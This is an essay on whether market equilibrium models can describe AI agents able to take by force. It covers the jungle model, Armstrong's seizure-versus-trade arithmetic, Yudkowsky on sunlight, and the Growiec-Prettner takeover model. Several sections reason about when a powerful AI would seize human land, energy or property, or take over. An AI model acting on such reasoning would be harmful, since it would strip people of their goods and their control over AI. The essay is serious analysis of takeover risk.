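# Can market models describe agents that can take instead of trade?

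## What a market model assumes about taking part

General equilibrium theory models a whole economy at once. It assumes that prices adjust until every market clears, so that buyers don't want more of any good than sellers supply. Léon Walras built the first such model in the nineteenth century from equations for supply and demand, but he had no convincing proof that the equations have a solution. Arrow and Debreu (1954) gave such a proof under fairly weak assumptions in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, and their model became the standard version of the theory. Economists now use models of this family to think about economies in which AI systems do much of the work. Nobody in the standard version can take what somebody else owns, so critics doubt that it can describe very capable AI systems, which might be able to.

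### The Arrow-Debreu economy

The model begins with a list of goods, including kinds of labour. Arrow and Debreu count the same physical thing at two places or two dates as two different goods, so wheat delivered next March has its own price. Firms turn some goods into others. A consumer can be an individual, a family or an institution. Each has a utility function that ranks bundles of goods, and each starts with shares in the profits of firms and an endowment, made up of the goods the consumer owns before any trade. Economists call this a private ownership economy because every endowment and every share has an owner from the start.

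Everyone takes prices as given. Write p for the list of prices, eᵢ for consumer i's endowment, yⱼ for firm j's production plan (outputs positive, inputs negative) and αᵢⱼ for i's share in firm j. Consumer i may then choose any bundle xᵢ with

p·xᵢ ≤ p·eᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (p·yⱼ)

where p·x means price times quantity, added up over all goods. The left side is what the bundle costs. The right side is what the endowment would fetch on the market plus dividends. (Wages sit on the left, because the model treats labour supplied as negative consumption.) The bundles that pass this test make up the consumer's budget set. A competitive equilibrium is a list of prices and a plan for everybody such that each firm makes the largest profit it can, each consumer has the best bundle in its budget set, and no good is in short supply. A good left over in equilibrium has a price of zero.

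Voluntary participation, also called individual rationality, is the condition that no agent ends up worse off than if it had kept its endowment and refused to trade. Arrow and Debreu do not impose this condition because it follows from the budget set. Agent i's income is the value of its endowment plus its dividends, which cannot be negative because a firm can always shut down and earn nothing. So agent i can afford eᵢ at any prices. Since it chooses the best bundle it can afford, uᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(eᵢ).

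That argument requires eᵢ to be still there when trading opens. Arrow and Debreu set up their proof as a kind of game whose players are the consumers, the firms and a fictitious participant who picks the prices. A consumer can only choose a bundle in its budget set. Other players can affect consumer i only through prices and dividends, so none of them can take part of eᵢ and add it to their own holdings. The mathematics could include such a move, because what Arrow and Debreu call an abstract economy is a game in which one player's choice may alter the other players' options as well as their payoffs. They needed this generality because prices alter budgets, and theft alters budgets too. This doesn't establish whether an equilibrium would still exist with theft in the game.

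### Two owners, two goods

Suppose A owns 8 units of good x and 2 of good y, while B owns 2 of x and 8 of y. Both have utility x times y, so each starts with a utility of 16. An agent with this utility does best by spending half its income on each good. If y costs 1 and x costs p, A's income is 8p + 2 and B's is 2p + 8, so together they want to spend 5p + 5 on x. This equals 10p, the cost of all 10 units of x, only when p = 1. At that price, each agent has an income of 10 and buys 5 units of each good.

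| | A holds | B holds | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before trade | (8, 2) | (2, 8) | 16 | 16 |
| Competitive equilibrium | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 25 | 25 |
| A takes everything | (10, 10) | (0, 0) | 100 | 0 |

A would much prefer the last row, but the bundle (10, 10) costs 20 and A has only 10. This budget limit is the only thing that stops A from getting the bundle, since the model contains no locks, courts or resistance from B.

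Voluntary participation guarantees each agent only the utility of its endowment. Suppose a third trader, C, arrives with 20 units of y and no x. Because y is now plentiful, the price of x rises to 3, and B, who mostly has y to sell, ends up with about 2.3 units of x and 7 of y. B's utility drops from 25 to 16.3. B has lost nearly all its gains from trade, though nobody has taken any of its goods. Voluntary participation still holds, because B's endowment alone would give it a utility of 16. A very productive AI that sold what B sells would have the same effect.

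### The welfare theorems

Economists value the model largely because of two theorems about Pareto efficiency. An allocation is Pareto efficient when no change to it would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off.

The first welfare theorem is that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. The following proof, for an economy of pure exchange, is close to the one in an essay on Arrow from the Econometric Society. Suppose another allocation made one person better off and nobody worse off. At the equilibrium prices, that person's new bundle must cost more than their income, or they would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least their income, or they could have afforded something better than what they chose. The new allocation therefore costs more in total than all the goods in the economy are worth, so there are not enough goods to carry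 it out.

The theorem's usual textbook conditions are that everything people care about has a market, that agents take prices as given and always want a little more of something, and that nobody's actions have unpriced side effects. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026), which restates the theorem for economies with autonomous AI, adds some conditions that usually go unstated, including a fixed set of agents whose welfare counts and preferences that come from outside the economy. The proof requires fixed preferences because "better off" has to mean the same thing before and after trade. It requires much less about ownership. Incomes come from endowments, but it doesn't matter how agents got those endowments. If A robbed B the night before the market opened, the resulting equilibrium would be just as efficient.

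Conversely, by the second welfare theorem, any Pareto efficient allocation is a competitive equilibrium for some assignment of endowments, given further assumptions, chiefly that people like mixtures of goods and that firms have no economies of scale. With A and B, the efficient allocations are those that give A equal amounts of the two goods and B the rest. A and B will trade to (7, 7) for A and (3, 3) for B if someone first moves 2 units of each good from B to A. B ends with a utility of 9, down from 16 before the transfer. The transfer is involuntary, although the trading that follows is voluntary. *General Equilibrium Theory*, a critical essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, objects that separating efficiency from fairness in this way presupposes a government that has the information and tools to make such transfers and that people can rely on to make the right ones. The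 classical theory therefore does include taking, but by an authority that is not one of the agents.

Efficiency alone is a poor guide to whether anybody was forced. Every k from 0 to 10 gives an efficient allocation, but only those from 4 to 6 leave both A and B with at least the 16 they started with. The core applies a similar test to groups as well as individuals. It is the set of allocations from which no person or group could do better by withdrawing and sharing out what they brought. A competitive equilibrium always lies in the core. The textbook chapter *Welfare Properties of "Jungle" Exchange* gives an example in which four people can be assigned four houses in 24 ways. Five of these assignments are efficient, but only the one the market reaches is in the core. The chapter treats membership of the core as the essence of non-coercive exchange, which seems right, provided that people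 who withdraw can take their endowments with them.

### Starving in equilibrium

The right to refuse a trade protects people who can live on what they already have. Arrow and Debreu ruled out everyone else by assumption. They excluded from a consumer's options any bundle too small to live on, and they assumed that each person could live on their initial stock and still have some of every good left to sell. They called the second assumption "clearly unrealistic" and proved another version of their theorem in which each person only has to be able to supply some type of labour that is always productive. In both versions, everyone has something to sell at a positive price.

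Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, drop the guarantee of survival and work out what happens in the market. Their main example is a farming economy in which land and labour combine in fixed proportions. Suppose, for illustration, that a unit of corn takes one unit of land and one of labour. Each person can supply 2 units of labour and needs 1 unit of corn to live. There are 1.5 units of land per head, enough to grow 50 per cent more corn than everyone needs, but 40 per cent of the people own no land.

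If everyone lived, there would be 2 units of labour per head on land that can use only 1.5. Competition for work would push the wage to zero and people without land could not eat, so no equilibrium keeps everyone alive. In the equilibrium that Coles and Hammond construct, the wage is just enough for a worker to survive on, and a quarter of the population starves, all of them landless. Which of the landless find work and live is arbitrary. People with land eat 2.25 units each on average.

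This outcome is Pareto efficient. All the land is in use, so feeding a starving person would mean taking corn from someone else. Voluntary participation also holds, because those who starve would have starved without trade. In Coles and Hammond's analysis, sharing out the land would save everyone, and so would taxing land rents (at two thirds, with these numbers) to pay everyone an equal grant. A food subsidy would save nobody, though this result depends on the fixed proportions.

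The example shows that AI could endanger people without anyone using force. If machines made human labour worthless, people with nothing else to sell could die in an orderly market, and adding theft to the model would not help explain their deaths.

### Power, coercion and persuasion

Power is the ability to change what another agent holds or does without paying a price the other agent would freely accept. The "market power" that economists attribute to a monopolist is different, because the monopolist's customers can still refuse to trade and keep what they have.

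Coercion is power exercised by seizure or by threat. Seizure is the simpler case, because a threatened victim still makes a choice. In the textbook chapter's example, a robber demands a wallet and a watch on pain of death, and the victim who hands them over has chosen the better of two options, as a shopper would. But a trader's offer leaves the other person's endowment in place and adds an option, whereas a threat first removes the endowment from the options. Suppose A threatens to burn everything B owns unless B gives up all but one unit of each good. B will comply, since a utility of 1 is better than 0, but without A, B's utility would have been 16. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) quote a definition of power by the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis that is based on this capacity to influence others by threatening a sanction.

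Persuasion is influence on what another agent believes or wants. Most of it is harmless, and much of it is useful. It counts as power when it leads the agent to act against its own interest, and Piccione and Rubinstein include that case among the forms power takes. Suppose A persuades B to care only about x, and B then willingly gives A all 8 of its y for one unit of x. B's utility rises from 2 to 3 under its new preferences but falls from 16 to 0 under its old ones, while A's rises from 16 to 70. The trade passes a check for voluntary participation that uses B's present preferences. The model gives each agent only one set of preferences, so it cannot be used to determine which set expresses B's real interest.

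### The dispute

*Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task a person can), argues that economists change the parameters of their models but not the structure, and that this makes most of their work on the subject irrelevant or misleading. Force and manipulation are the obvious candidates for the missing structure, because market theory assumes that every endowment is safe and every preference is fixed. Economics may still be able to supply them. Piccione and Rubinstein modeled force in about the simplest way possible, by replacing endowments with a ranking of strength, but their model leaves out the losses from fighting and how much people would choose to produce. Omitting force and manipulation may also matter less than it first appears. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues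 that even an AI far stronger than humanity and indifferent to it would often trade with people or tax them, because people it had ruined would produce nothing more for it to take. This argument holds only if the AI keeps wanting what people make and, where people have no rival AI to flee to, is patient enough to wait for it.

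## The case that economic models of AI leave out force

In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (February 2026), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objects to how economists simplify the world before they do the mathematics, which he thinks is usually right. They reduce the world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations, and that choice determines what can happen in the model. Some of the assumptions made at this step are so basic that most papers never list them. They worked well enough for earlier technologies, but Kulveit expects several to fail for very capable AI.

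### Property rights as an assumption

Most economic models assume that people have well-defined, enforced property rights. Kulveit notes that, physically, such a right is often a row in a database that a state or a company runs. The row matters because the state has a monopoly on violence, can see who is doing what, and is willing to act as an independent enforcer. Totalitarian, communist and colonial governments have shown that private property depends on power even where everyone involved is human. So an economist who assumes stable property also assumes something about who governs. That assumption does little harm in a study of next year's wheat price, but in a study of very capable AI it may settle the main question in advance, because AI could change who can use violence and who runs the databases.

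Kulveit raises similar objections. AIs might own capital and spend it on their own goals, they can copy themselves, which makes it hard to count the agents in the market, and they may be able to change what people want.

One of his two named targets is the essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), in which the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation will probably make inequality grow without end, until the descendants of today's most patient AI investors control the galaxies. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) listed eight premises behind this conclusion and agreed that it follows from them. He counted four that the essay leaves unstated: that humanity survives and thrives, that humans remain the main owners of capital, that they can still invest sensibly when AIs outthink them, and that everyone respects private property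 indefinitely and at any scale. He also saw a tension in Trammell and Patel's call for heavy taxes on wealth, which requires a government strong enough to override the owners of galaxies while nobody else may override them.

thezvi also reports a reply by Kulveit that goes further than calling a premise doubtful. If the human share of capital falls towards zero, the human share of the capacity for violence falls with it. Threats then stop giving people any leverage, and they lose control of the state. If Kulveit is right about this sequence, the process that Trammell and Patel describe would wear away the property rights that they need for their result.

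### Ten assumptions at 60 per cent

Kulveit supports the general complaint with a calculation. Suppose an analysis ignores ten considerations, each of which could reverse its result, and the usual view of each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The analysis then has a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, chance of holding.

Multiplying like this is valid if the ten assumptions are independent, or if each 60 per cent already takes the earlier assumptions as true. Otherwise the chance that all ten hold could be anything from zero to 60 per cent. The assumptions look correlated, since many of them depend on whether law and government survive. Suppose there is an even chance that they do, and that each assumption independently has a 95 per cent chance of holding if they survive and a 25 per cent chance if they don't. Each assumption still has a 60 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all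 ten hold is about 30 per cent, roughly fifty times Kulveit's figure.

Correlation can also help his case. He says that the assumptions in the worst papers conflict with each other, such as "comparative advantage keeps human labour relevant" and "AI is capital that anyone can buy and copy". The calculation is also odd because two mistakes would cancel if each one reversed a yes-or-no answer. With these numbers, the answer would then be right about half the time, which is no better than chance.

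The 0.6 per cent is therefore an illustration, and Kulveit presents it as one. When readers asked for real cases, he gave the central assumptions of Trammell and Patel's essay about a one in a hundred chance of being true, and those of Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* about one in a thousand. These are his judgments about where AI development is heading, and somebody who expects institutions to last will give much higher probabilities.

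### Comparative advantage and being left alone

The most popular economic argument for expecting AIs to deal peacefully with people is based on David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. Ricardo showed in the early nineteenth century that two countries can both gain from trade, even when one is better at producing everything, if each concentrates on the good it can make by giving up less of the other good than its trading partner would.

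In *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, Stuart Armstrong gives the example of a person and an AI who both use energy to make hamburgers and cat videos.

| | Energy per hamburger | Energy per video | Hamburgers given up per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules | 1 |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules | 4 |

The AI is 2,000 times as efficient as the person at making hamburgers and 500 times as efficient at making videos, but both gain if the person trades each video for between one and four hamburgers. If they trade one video for two hamburgers, the person spends 10,000 joules making the video instead of 20,000 making the hamburgers. The AI spends 10 joules making the hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20 joules to make.

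Trade is said to leave both parties better off than they would have been alone. The pseudonymous writer Sherrinford argues in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* that this comparison only makes sense if each party owns itself and can choose to be left alone. This is the assumption of voluntary participation again, with self-sufficiency as the endowment. Sherrinford imagines an evil double of Ricardo who writes about an England that has conquered Portugal. The dictator of England should still assign wine and cloth to whichever country gives up less to make them, so the theory of specialisation still holds. But how much the Portuguese consume depends on what the dictator wants, and Portuguese workers who refuse to take part die.

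Armstrong then compares trade with seizure. If the AI seized the 10,000 joules that the person uses to make one video, it could make 500 videos. Trading for that one video saves the AI only 10 joules, enough to make half a video. Seizure therefore gains the AI a thousand times as much as trade, and the ratio grows as the AI becomes more efficient. A large absolute advantage, which is harmless in Ricardo's theory, gives the AI a reason to attack in this example.

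Armstrong adds that if the person could make 100 videos a day and the world lasted one day, the AI would try to seize the energy even at odds of one in fifty thousand. This seems too low on his own numbers. Write S for what the AI gets if seizure succeeds, T for what it gains from trade, and L for anything else it loses if seizure fails. Seizure with a chance of success q is worth attempting when qS − (1 − q)L > T, which gives

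q > (T + L) / (S + L)

A day's energy is worth 50,000 videos to the AI, and a day's trade is worth 50. If the AI would lose only the trade by failing, trying to seize the energy is worthwhile when the chance of success is better than one in a thousand. If other agents would punish failure and the AI would lose property worth a million videos, the chance must be at least about 95 per cent. Making the AI ten times as efficient hardly changes this second threshold, because the property it risks also becomes ten times as productive.

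Armstrong allows that an AI would hold back if it expected to lose more by trying. The size of that loss, L, then protects the person, and comparative advantage does not affect L. His conclusion that trade provides no extra security is nearly right. A larger T raises the threshold in the formula, but the effect is tiny with these numbers.

### Land, sunlight and replacement

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, applies the same reasoning to land and energy. He is answering people who expect superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) to leave Earth alone because the solar system has so many other resources. Earth catches about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up that fraction of its energy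 by leaving a gap for us. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault could easily afford but won't hand over unless he wants to.

Yudkowsky says Arnault would pay $77 for a biscuit only if he valued it at more than $77 and couldn't get it more cheaply elsewhere. Ricardo's theory doesn't imply that people could pay for sunlight, because it doesn't imply that they can turn $77 worth of it into more than a superintelligence could. Yudkowsky makes the same point about European settlers, to whom Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more than Native Americans' land. Sherrinford would instead say that Ricardo's theory does imply that the Europeans could get richer by trading and leaving the land alone, but doesn't rule out that they could get even richer by taking it.

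The argument about sunlight is incomplete, however, because people who owned the sunlight could sell it instead of producing anything with it. In Armstrong's example, AIs competing for the person's 10,000 joules would bid the price up to nearly 500 videos, and the person would stop making videos and live on the proceeds. A single AI with no competitors could offer much less. So the 500 videos measure both what the energy would earn for a secure owner and what a thief would gain. A large gap in ability would therefore make the owner rich if their rights were enforceable, but a target for theft if they weren't.

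Secure rights do not help people who own only their labour, such as the landless workers in Coles and Hammond's farming economy. Yudkowsky remarks that the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour "just ontologically goes on existing". His point applies to starvation in a market as well as to seizure.

The theory also assumes a fixed set of traders. An AI with the will and the opportunity could get rid of the people and use their land and energy to support a better trading partner. In the example, the 10,000 joules behind the person's one video would let a second AI make 500 videos. Kulveit makes a related point about opportunity cost. A busy human expert gains by hiring an assistant because the expert has only so many hours. An AI that needs more hours can start another copy of itself, so a human's work is worth no more to it than the cost of running the copy. Kulveit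 says the theory could remain literally true even if the price of human labour fell ten thousand times below the minimum wage.

Horses are the usual precedent. The number of working horses in Britain peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924. Every one of them could have stayed in work at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed. Sherrinford objects that this isn't a failure of comparative advantage, because horses never traded with their owners and could not opt out. That seems right, and it shows that the horses had no property to fall back on when their labour lost its value. If they had owned pasture and been able to keep it, they would not have needed a wage.

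### What Restrepo's model holds fixed

Whether economists really leave all this out is something one can check. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, has written one of the clearest recent models of an economy with AGI. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that for every kind of work there is some finite amount of compute (computing power) that can do it, and that the economy's total compute grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing without either more of it or an unlimited rise in its value. Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. In the simple case where all work is of this kind, output in the long run is

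Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is total compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate everybody's labour, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Workers earn A times the compute that they save. Their wages stay positive but stop growing, while Q keeps rising. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and up to 10⁵⁴ for all the computers that could one day exist. Eight billion people would then supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total, and labour's share of income would shrink to almost nothing.

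Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given and studies a competitive equilibrium, in which workers and compute each earn what they add to output. His derivation doesn't depend on who owns the compute. In his closing discussion, he notes that its owners will receive most of the income and suggests a universal income or public ownership of compute. No agent in the model can take compute or anything else from another.

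One of his results depends on people being left alone. He shows that total wages can never fall below their level before AGI. In the proof, a small, representative group of workers is sent to a zone without AI, where they produce what such a group produced before AGI. Competition has already made total output as large as possible, so the move can't raise it. This means the group was adding at least as much to the AI economy as it makes in the zone. But if an AI could raid the zone or forbid it, people's ability in principle to go back to their old lives would not set a minimum for their income.

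Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails for wages if production also needs something else that is scarce, such as land, because the zone must compete with the AI economy for it. Suppose a worker on one acre grows a unit of food, and an AI could use the acre to make goods worth 100 units. The rent rises towards 100, and a worker with no land can't pay it. Restrepo answers that wages and rents taken together would still rise, and that people own land "just as we own labor". In a market, this is a good answer for people who have land, but it relies on a premise about ownership that Kulveit and Yudkowsky doubt.

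Restrepo's examples of bottleneck work include national security and policing, and in the model machines eventually take part in all such work. The systems that protect property would therefore run largely on compute, but in the model they only add to output. The model leaves out whether they would keep protecting human owners.

### Takeover as a probability

Kulveit's charge does not fit every economist. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put AI takeover at the centre of a growth model. They write p₁ for the probability that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. The probability that it then takes over is p₂. With probability p₃ its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. If they don't, there is still a probability p₄ that it cannot correct its goals when circumstances change. The chance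 of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Setting all four probabilities to one half gives 19 per cent. Each is conditional on the earlier steps, so multiplying them doesn't require the steps to be independent, whereas Kulveit's multiplication does. The inputs are still guesses, as Growiec and Prettner say. Their example of an optimist's view, in which AI is certain to arrive and the chance of takeover is 30 per cent, gives almost the same total, 20 per cent.

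In Growiec and Prettner's account, takeover doesn't have to be violent. People might hand decisions to AIs because firms that kept slower human managers would lose to firms that didn't, or an AI might claim authority after a conflict over energy and raw materials. The second case involves power in this report's sense, while the first may be a series of voluntary transactions, but p₂ includes both. Growiec and Prettner discuss the reasons for takeover at length, but in their mathematics p₂ is a fixed number that doesn't depend on what the AI would gain from taking over, what it would lose if it failed, or what people could offer it to refrain.

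After takeover there is no market left. The AI becomes a planner for the whole economy. In the worst case it maximises its own satisfaction from some good C† that people have no use for, subject to

K̇ = Y − C† − δK

where K̇ is the growth of the capital stock, Y is total output and δK is wear and tear. The equation contains no prices, no human endowments and no human consumption. The AI acquired everything at date zero without a fight, and people die at once. Growiec and Prettner's question is how much risk a benevolent planner should accept in return for faster growth. With realistic risk aversion, they find that such a planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk and might prefer not to develop the technology at all.

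A fixed probability is enough for that purpose, but it is less useful for working out when an AI would choose to seize, tax or trade. That would require deriving p₂ from a comparison like the one between S, T and L above.

### The economists' defence

An economist can defend Restrepo's approach by saying that it asks what happens to wages and growth if law and markets last. Kulveit accepts such work if economists state clearly where it applies, and he names Anton Korinek as an economist who avoids the mistakes he describes. He objects when careful mathematics about a narrow case then circulates in summaries and posts as a forecast for the world. One economist who replied to him agreed and blamed the journals, where referees dislike unfamiliar set-ups and small changes to established models are much easier to publish.

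Another reader thought Trammell could simply state that he assumes well-aligned AI and surviving institutions, without listing ten assumptions. Kulveit answered that it matters whom the AI is aligned to. For example, a philanthropist could set up a foundation to advance science, put AIs in charge because they are more reliable than human trustees, and let it reinvest everything it earns. The foundation would obey its founder's instructions and break no law, but no human would ever receive its income. This is a good reason for a longer disclaimer. It is also a case in which people lose out even though property rights hold perfectly.

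A third reader thought that predictions of explosive growth or of a shrinking labour share would hold even if agents could take by force. This is largely true of Restrepo's model. Output grows with compute whoever owns the compute, and as Sherrinford's dictator shows, a conqueror also has reason to produce efficiently. However, what counts as output would depend on the conqueror's tastes, and a war could destroy much of the compute. The results about who gets what do need secure property: that workers earn the value they add, that total wages never fall below their old level, and that landowners collect the higher rents. People rely on these results when they argue that AI will leave them better off.

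History gives the argument from specialisation some support. Over the past three centuries, growing populations and better transport made ordinary workers compete with many millions of others, some of them better at every task, yet ordinary workers' incomes still rose a great deal. By one estimate, labour has received between 50 and 60 per cent of income for 200 years. But employers could not copy their best workers, and they mostly had to pay the rest rather than seize their property. Even defenders of the argument concede that comparative advantage guarantees people something useful to do, but not a wage they can live on.

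The defence still has to explain why law would last when the strongest agents could break it. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi discusses his proposal to let AIs own property. In thezvi's summary, this would give them a stake in the legal system. But thezvi replies that AIs could agree to take what humans own while respecting one another's property, as powerful groups have often done to wealthy groups without power. Giving AIs a stake in the law protects humans only if AIs can't deny humans legal protection without weakening their own claims.

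## An equilibrium model in which the strong take from the weak

The dispute so far depends on what would happen if the strongest agents could ignore property rights. Piccione and Rubinstein worked this out for a very simple economy, which they call the jungle. They kept it as close as they could to the market model so that readers can compare the two models assumption by assumption.

### Holding without owning

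Like a market for existing goods, the jungle has a fixed total stock of each good and a set of agents with preferences. It replaces the market model's endowments with a ranking of the agents by strength, which all of them know. A stronger agent can take anything from a weaker one, and nobody fights because the weaker agent knows it would lose. *No Prices No Games!* (Richter and Rubinstein, 2024) restates the model in plainer terms. Its agents hold things but don't own them, and a strong agent can take a weaker agent's house just by showing up.

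Each agent also has a consumption set, the bundles it can consume. The set has an upper limit, and if it contains a bundle, it also contains any smaller bundle. Without such limits, the strongest agent would take everything.

Write w for the total stock of goods, zᵢ for what agent i holds and z₀ for the goods that nobody holds. These bundles must add up to w, and each zᵢ must lie in agent i's consumption set. The allocation is a jungle equilibrium if no agent i can find a bundle y in its consumption set that it prefers to zᵢ and that satisfies either

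y ≤ zᵢ + zⱼ for some weaker agent j, or y ≤ zᵢ + z₀

In other words, no agent wants anything it could get by robbing one weaker agent or by taking goods that no one holds. The inequality signs allow a robber to throw away goods it has no room for.

### The strongest chooses first

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an equilibrium exists by constructing one. The strongest agent picks its best bundle from the whole stock. The next strongest picks its best bundle from what remains, and so on down the ranking. Economists call this procedure serial dictatorship. The result is an equilibrium because each agent chose while everything that weaker agents end up with, and everything left over, was still available.

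Agents can reach the equilibrium without anyone organising a queue. In Richter and Rubinstein's version with n agents and n houses, every homeless agent goes in each round to the best house that is empty or has a weaker occupant. If several go to the same house, the strongest moves in. This process reaches the equilibrium in at most n rounds, because the strongest homeless agent always finds a house and anyone who loses a home in that round is weaker.

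Other equilibria can exist, because the definition only covers robbing one agent at a time. Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2017), in *Pareto efficiency in the jungle*, imagine a strong agent with no shoes and two weaker agents, one holding a left shoe and the other a right shoe. The strong agent would gain by robbing both but not by robbing only one, because a single shoe is useless. Piccione and Rubinstein exclude such cases by assuming a "smooth" jungle, in which preferences and consumption limits have no kinks and a little more of any good is always worth having. An agent that would gain from a large change would then also gain from adding a little of one good and giving up a little of another, and it can take the added amount from a single victim. So the outcome of serial dictatorship is the only equilibrium in a smooth jungle.

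This equilibrium is also Pareto efficient. Suppose another feasible allocation made somebody better off and nobody worse off, and consider the strongest agent whose bundle would change. Everyone stronger holds the same goods in both allocations, so this agent could have picked its new bundle when its turn came. It picked a different one, and smoothness implies that its best choice was unique, so the new bundle must be worse for it. This contradicts the supposition.

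### A and B without property rights

The example of A and B, the two owners from the first section, shows how little this theorem guarantees. A started with (8, 2) and B with (2, 8), and trade raised each one's utility, x times y, from 16 to 25. Now suppose A is stronger, nobody enforces ownership, and neither can consume more than 14 units in total.

A can hold at most 14 units, so it maximizes the product of x and y by holding 7 of each, which leaves B with 3 of each. To get there, A takes 5 units of y from B and drops 1 unit of x to make room, which B picks up. A's utility rises from 16 to 49, and B's falls from 16 to 9.

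The outcome is efficient, since A has the best bundle it can consume and B could only gain at A's expense. But B did not participate voluntarily, and it would have been better off keeping its endowment.

An economist who first observed this economy after the seizure might not detect that anything had been taken. If the economist records (7, 7) and (3, 3) as the endowments, they form an ordinary competitive equilibrium at equal prices, where A's goods are worth 14, B's are worth 6, and neither wants to trade. Voluntary participation also holds, because B's recorded endowment gives it a utility of 9 and B ends with 9. The condition can reveal only force used after the economist records who owns what. A market model of an economy with AI would have the same limitation if its starting date came after AIs had taken what they wanted.

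### Houses, gold and redistribution

Piccione and Rubinstein use an example with houses and gold to show that wealth can determine who gets what in a market, just as strength does in a jungle. A chief owns N houses and wants only gold. N merchants own different amounts of gold and want only houses, one each. In any market equilibrium, the richest merchant gets its favourite house, the next richest gets its favourite of the rest, and so on. If a poorer merchant had a house that a richer one preferred to its own, the price could not exceed the poorer merchant's gold, so the richer merchant could have bought it. If the merchants' strength follows the same order as their wealth, and the chief is weakest, each merchant gets the same house in the jungle as in the market.

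The chief, the weakest agent in this jungle, can have all the gold because no merchant has any use for it. Weak agents can live well in the jungle if they want things that nobody stronger wants, though people and AIs would probably both want land and energy.

In the jungle, the counterpart of the second welfare theorem would be that every efficient allocation is an equilibrium under some ranking of strength, instead of some assignment of endowments. This is true for houses. In an efficient assignment, at least one agent must have its favourite house, because otherwise some group could swap houses and all gain. Ranking that agent strongest, removing it and its house, and repeating the process with the remaining agents produces the required ranking.

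With divisible goods, the theorem fails because there are finitely many rankings but usually infinitely many efficient allocations. Under the limit of 14 units, every efficient allocation gives A between 3 and 7 units of each good and gives B the rest. A gets 7 units of each good if A is stronger and 3 if B is stronger. No ranking produces anything in between, including the market's even split, so a government that could decide who was strongest could choose only between these two outcomes.

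### Prices that almost work

Piccione and Rubinstein also ask whether stronger agents are richer. Comparing wealth requires prices, and the natural choice is prices at which nobody would want to trade. They show that if such prices exist, then for agents with the same preferences and consumption limits, a stronger agent's goods are worth at least as much as a weaker one's.

When tastes differ, the strongest agent may be among the poorest. In an example from Richter and Rubinstein, four agents choose between two clubs with two places each. The strongest prefers club a, and the others prefer b. The strongest joins a, the next two fill b, and the weakest has to join a. A place in b must cost more than a place in a, or the weakest agent would buy one. So the strongest agent holds one of the cheaper places and is as poor as the weakest. Market wealth would be a poor measure of an AI's power if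 the AI wanted things that few others valued.

Sometimes no suitable prices exist. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example with 1 unit of the first good, 2.5 of the second and 2 of the third. Two agents can each consume up to 3 units in all, and both have the utility function

u = 3x₁ + 2√(x₂ + 3) + 2√(x₃ + 3)

The stronger agent takes one unit of each good, which leaves the weaker agent with 1.5 units of the second good and 1 of the third. The stronger agent has equal amounts of these two goods, so it would want to rearrange its purchases unless both goods had the same price. But at equal prices, the weaker agent would swap some of the second good for the third, so no prices satisfy both agents.

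Piccione and Rubinstein avoid this problem by making the first good extremely expensive relative to the other two. They set the prices of the other two goods in the ratio at which the weaker agent would exchange them, about 0.94 to 1, and then lower both towards zero. The weaker agent stops wanting to buy the first good. The stronger agent could still save a little by rearranging its purchases, but the saving buys less and less of the first good, so the bundle it wants gets closer to the one it has.

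They prove that every smooth jungle has such a sequence of prices, which is why they say prices "almost" support the outcome. Along the sequence, each agent's demand gets arbitrarily close to what it holds. The goods that stronger agents use up become infinitely expensive relative to those that weaker agents use up. The result is an unusual market in which each agent is infinitely richer than the one below it.

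### An appetite without a ceiling

The limit of 14 units decides how B fares. With other limits on A's appetite, the example gives these results:

| Most that A can consume | A holds | B holds | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 25 | 25 |
| 12 units | (6, 6) | (4, 4) | 36 | 16 |
| 14 units | (7, 7) | (3, 3) | 49 | 9 |
| 18 units | (9, 9) | (1, 1) | 81 | 1 |
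| No limit | (10, 10) | (0, 0) | 100 | 0 |

Up to a limit of 12, B does at least as well as it would have done alone, even though A could take everything.

Piccione and Rubinstein defend bounded appetites by arguing that people can physically consume only so much. They accept that people's desire for wealth may be unbounded, but attribute this to a wish for influence, display or status, which standard market models leave out as well. The defence is reasonable for people and food. It is much weaker for an AI that wants to run as many computations as possible, because such an AI could use any amount of energy and material. For that AI, the model gives only the result in the last row of the table.

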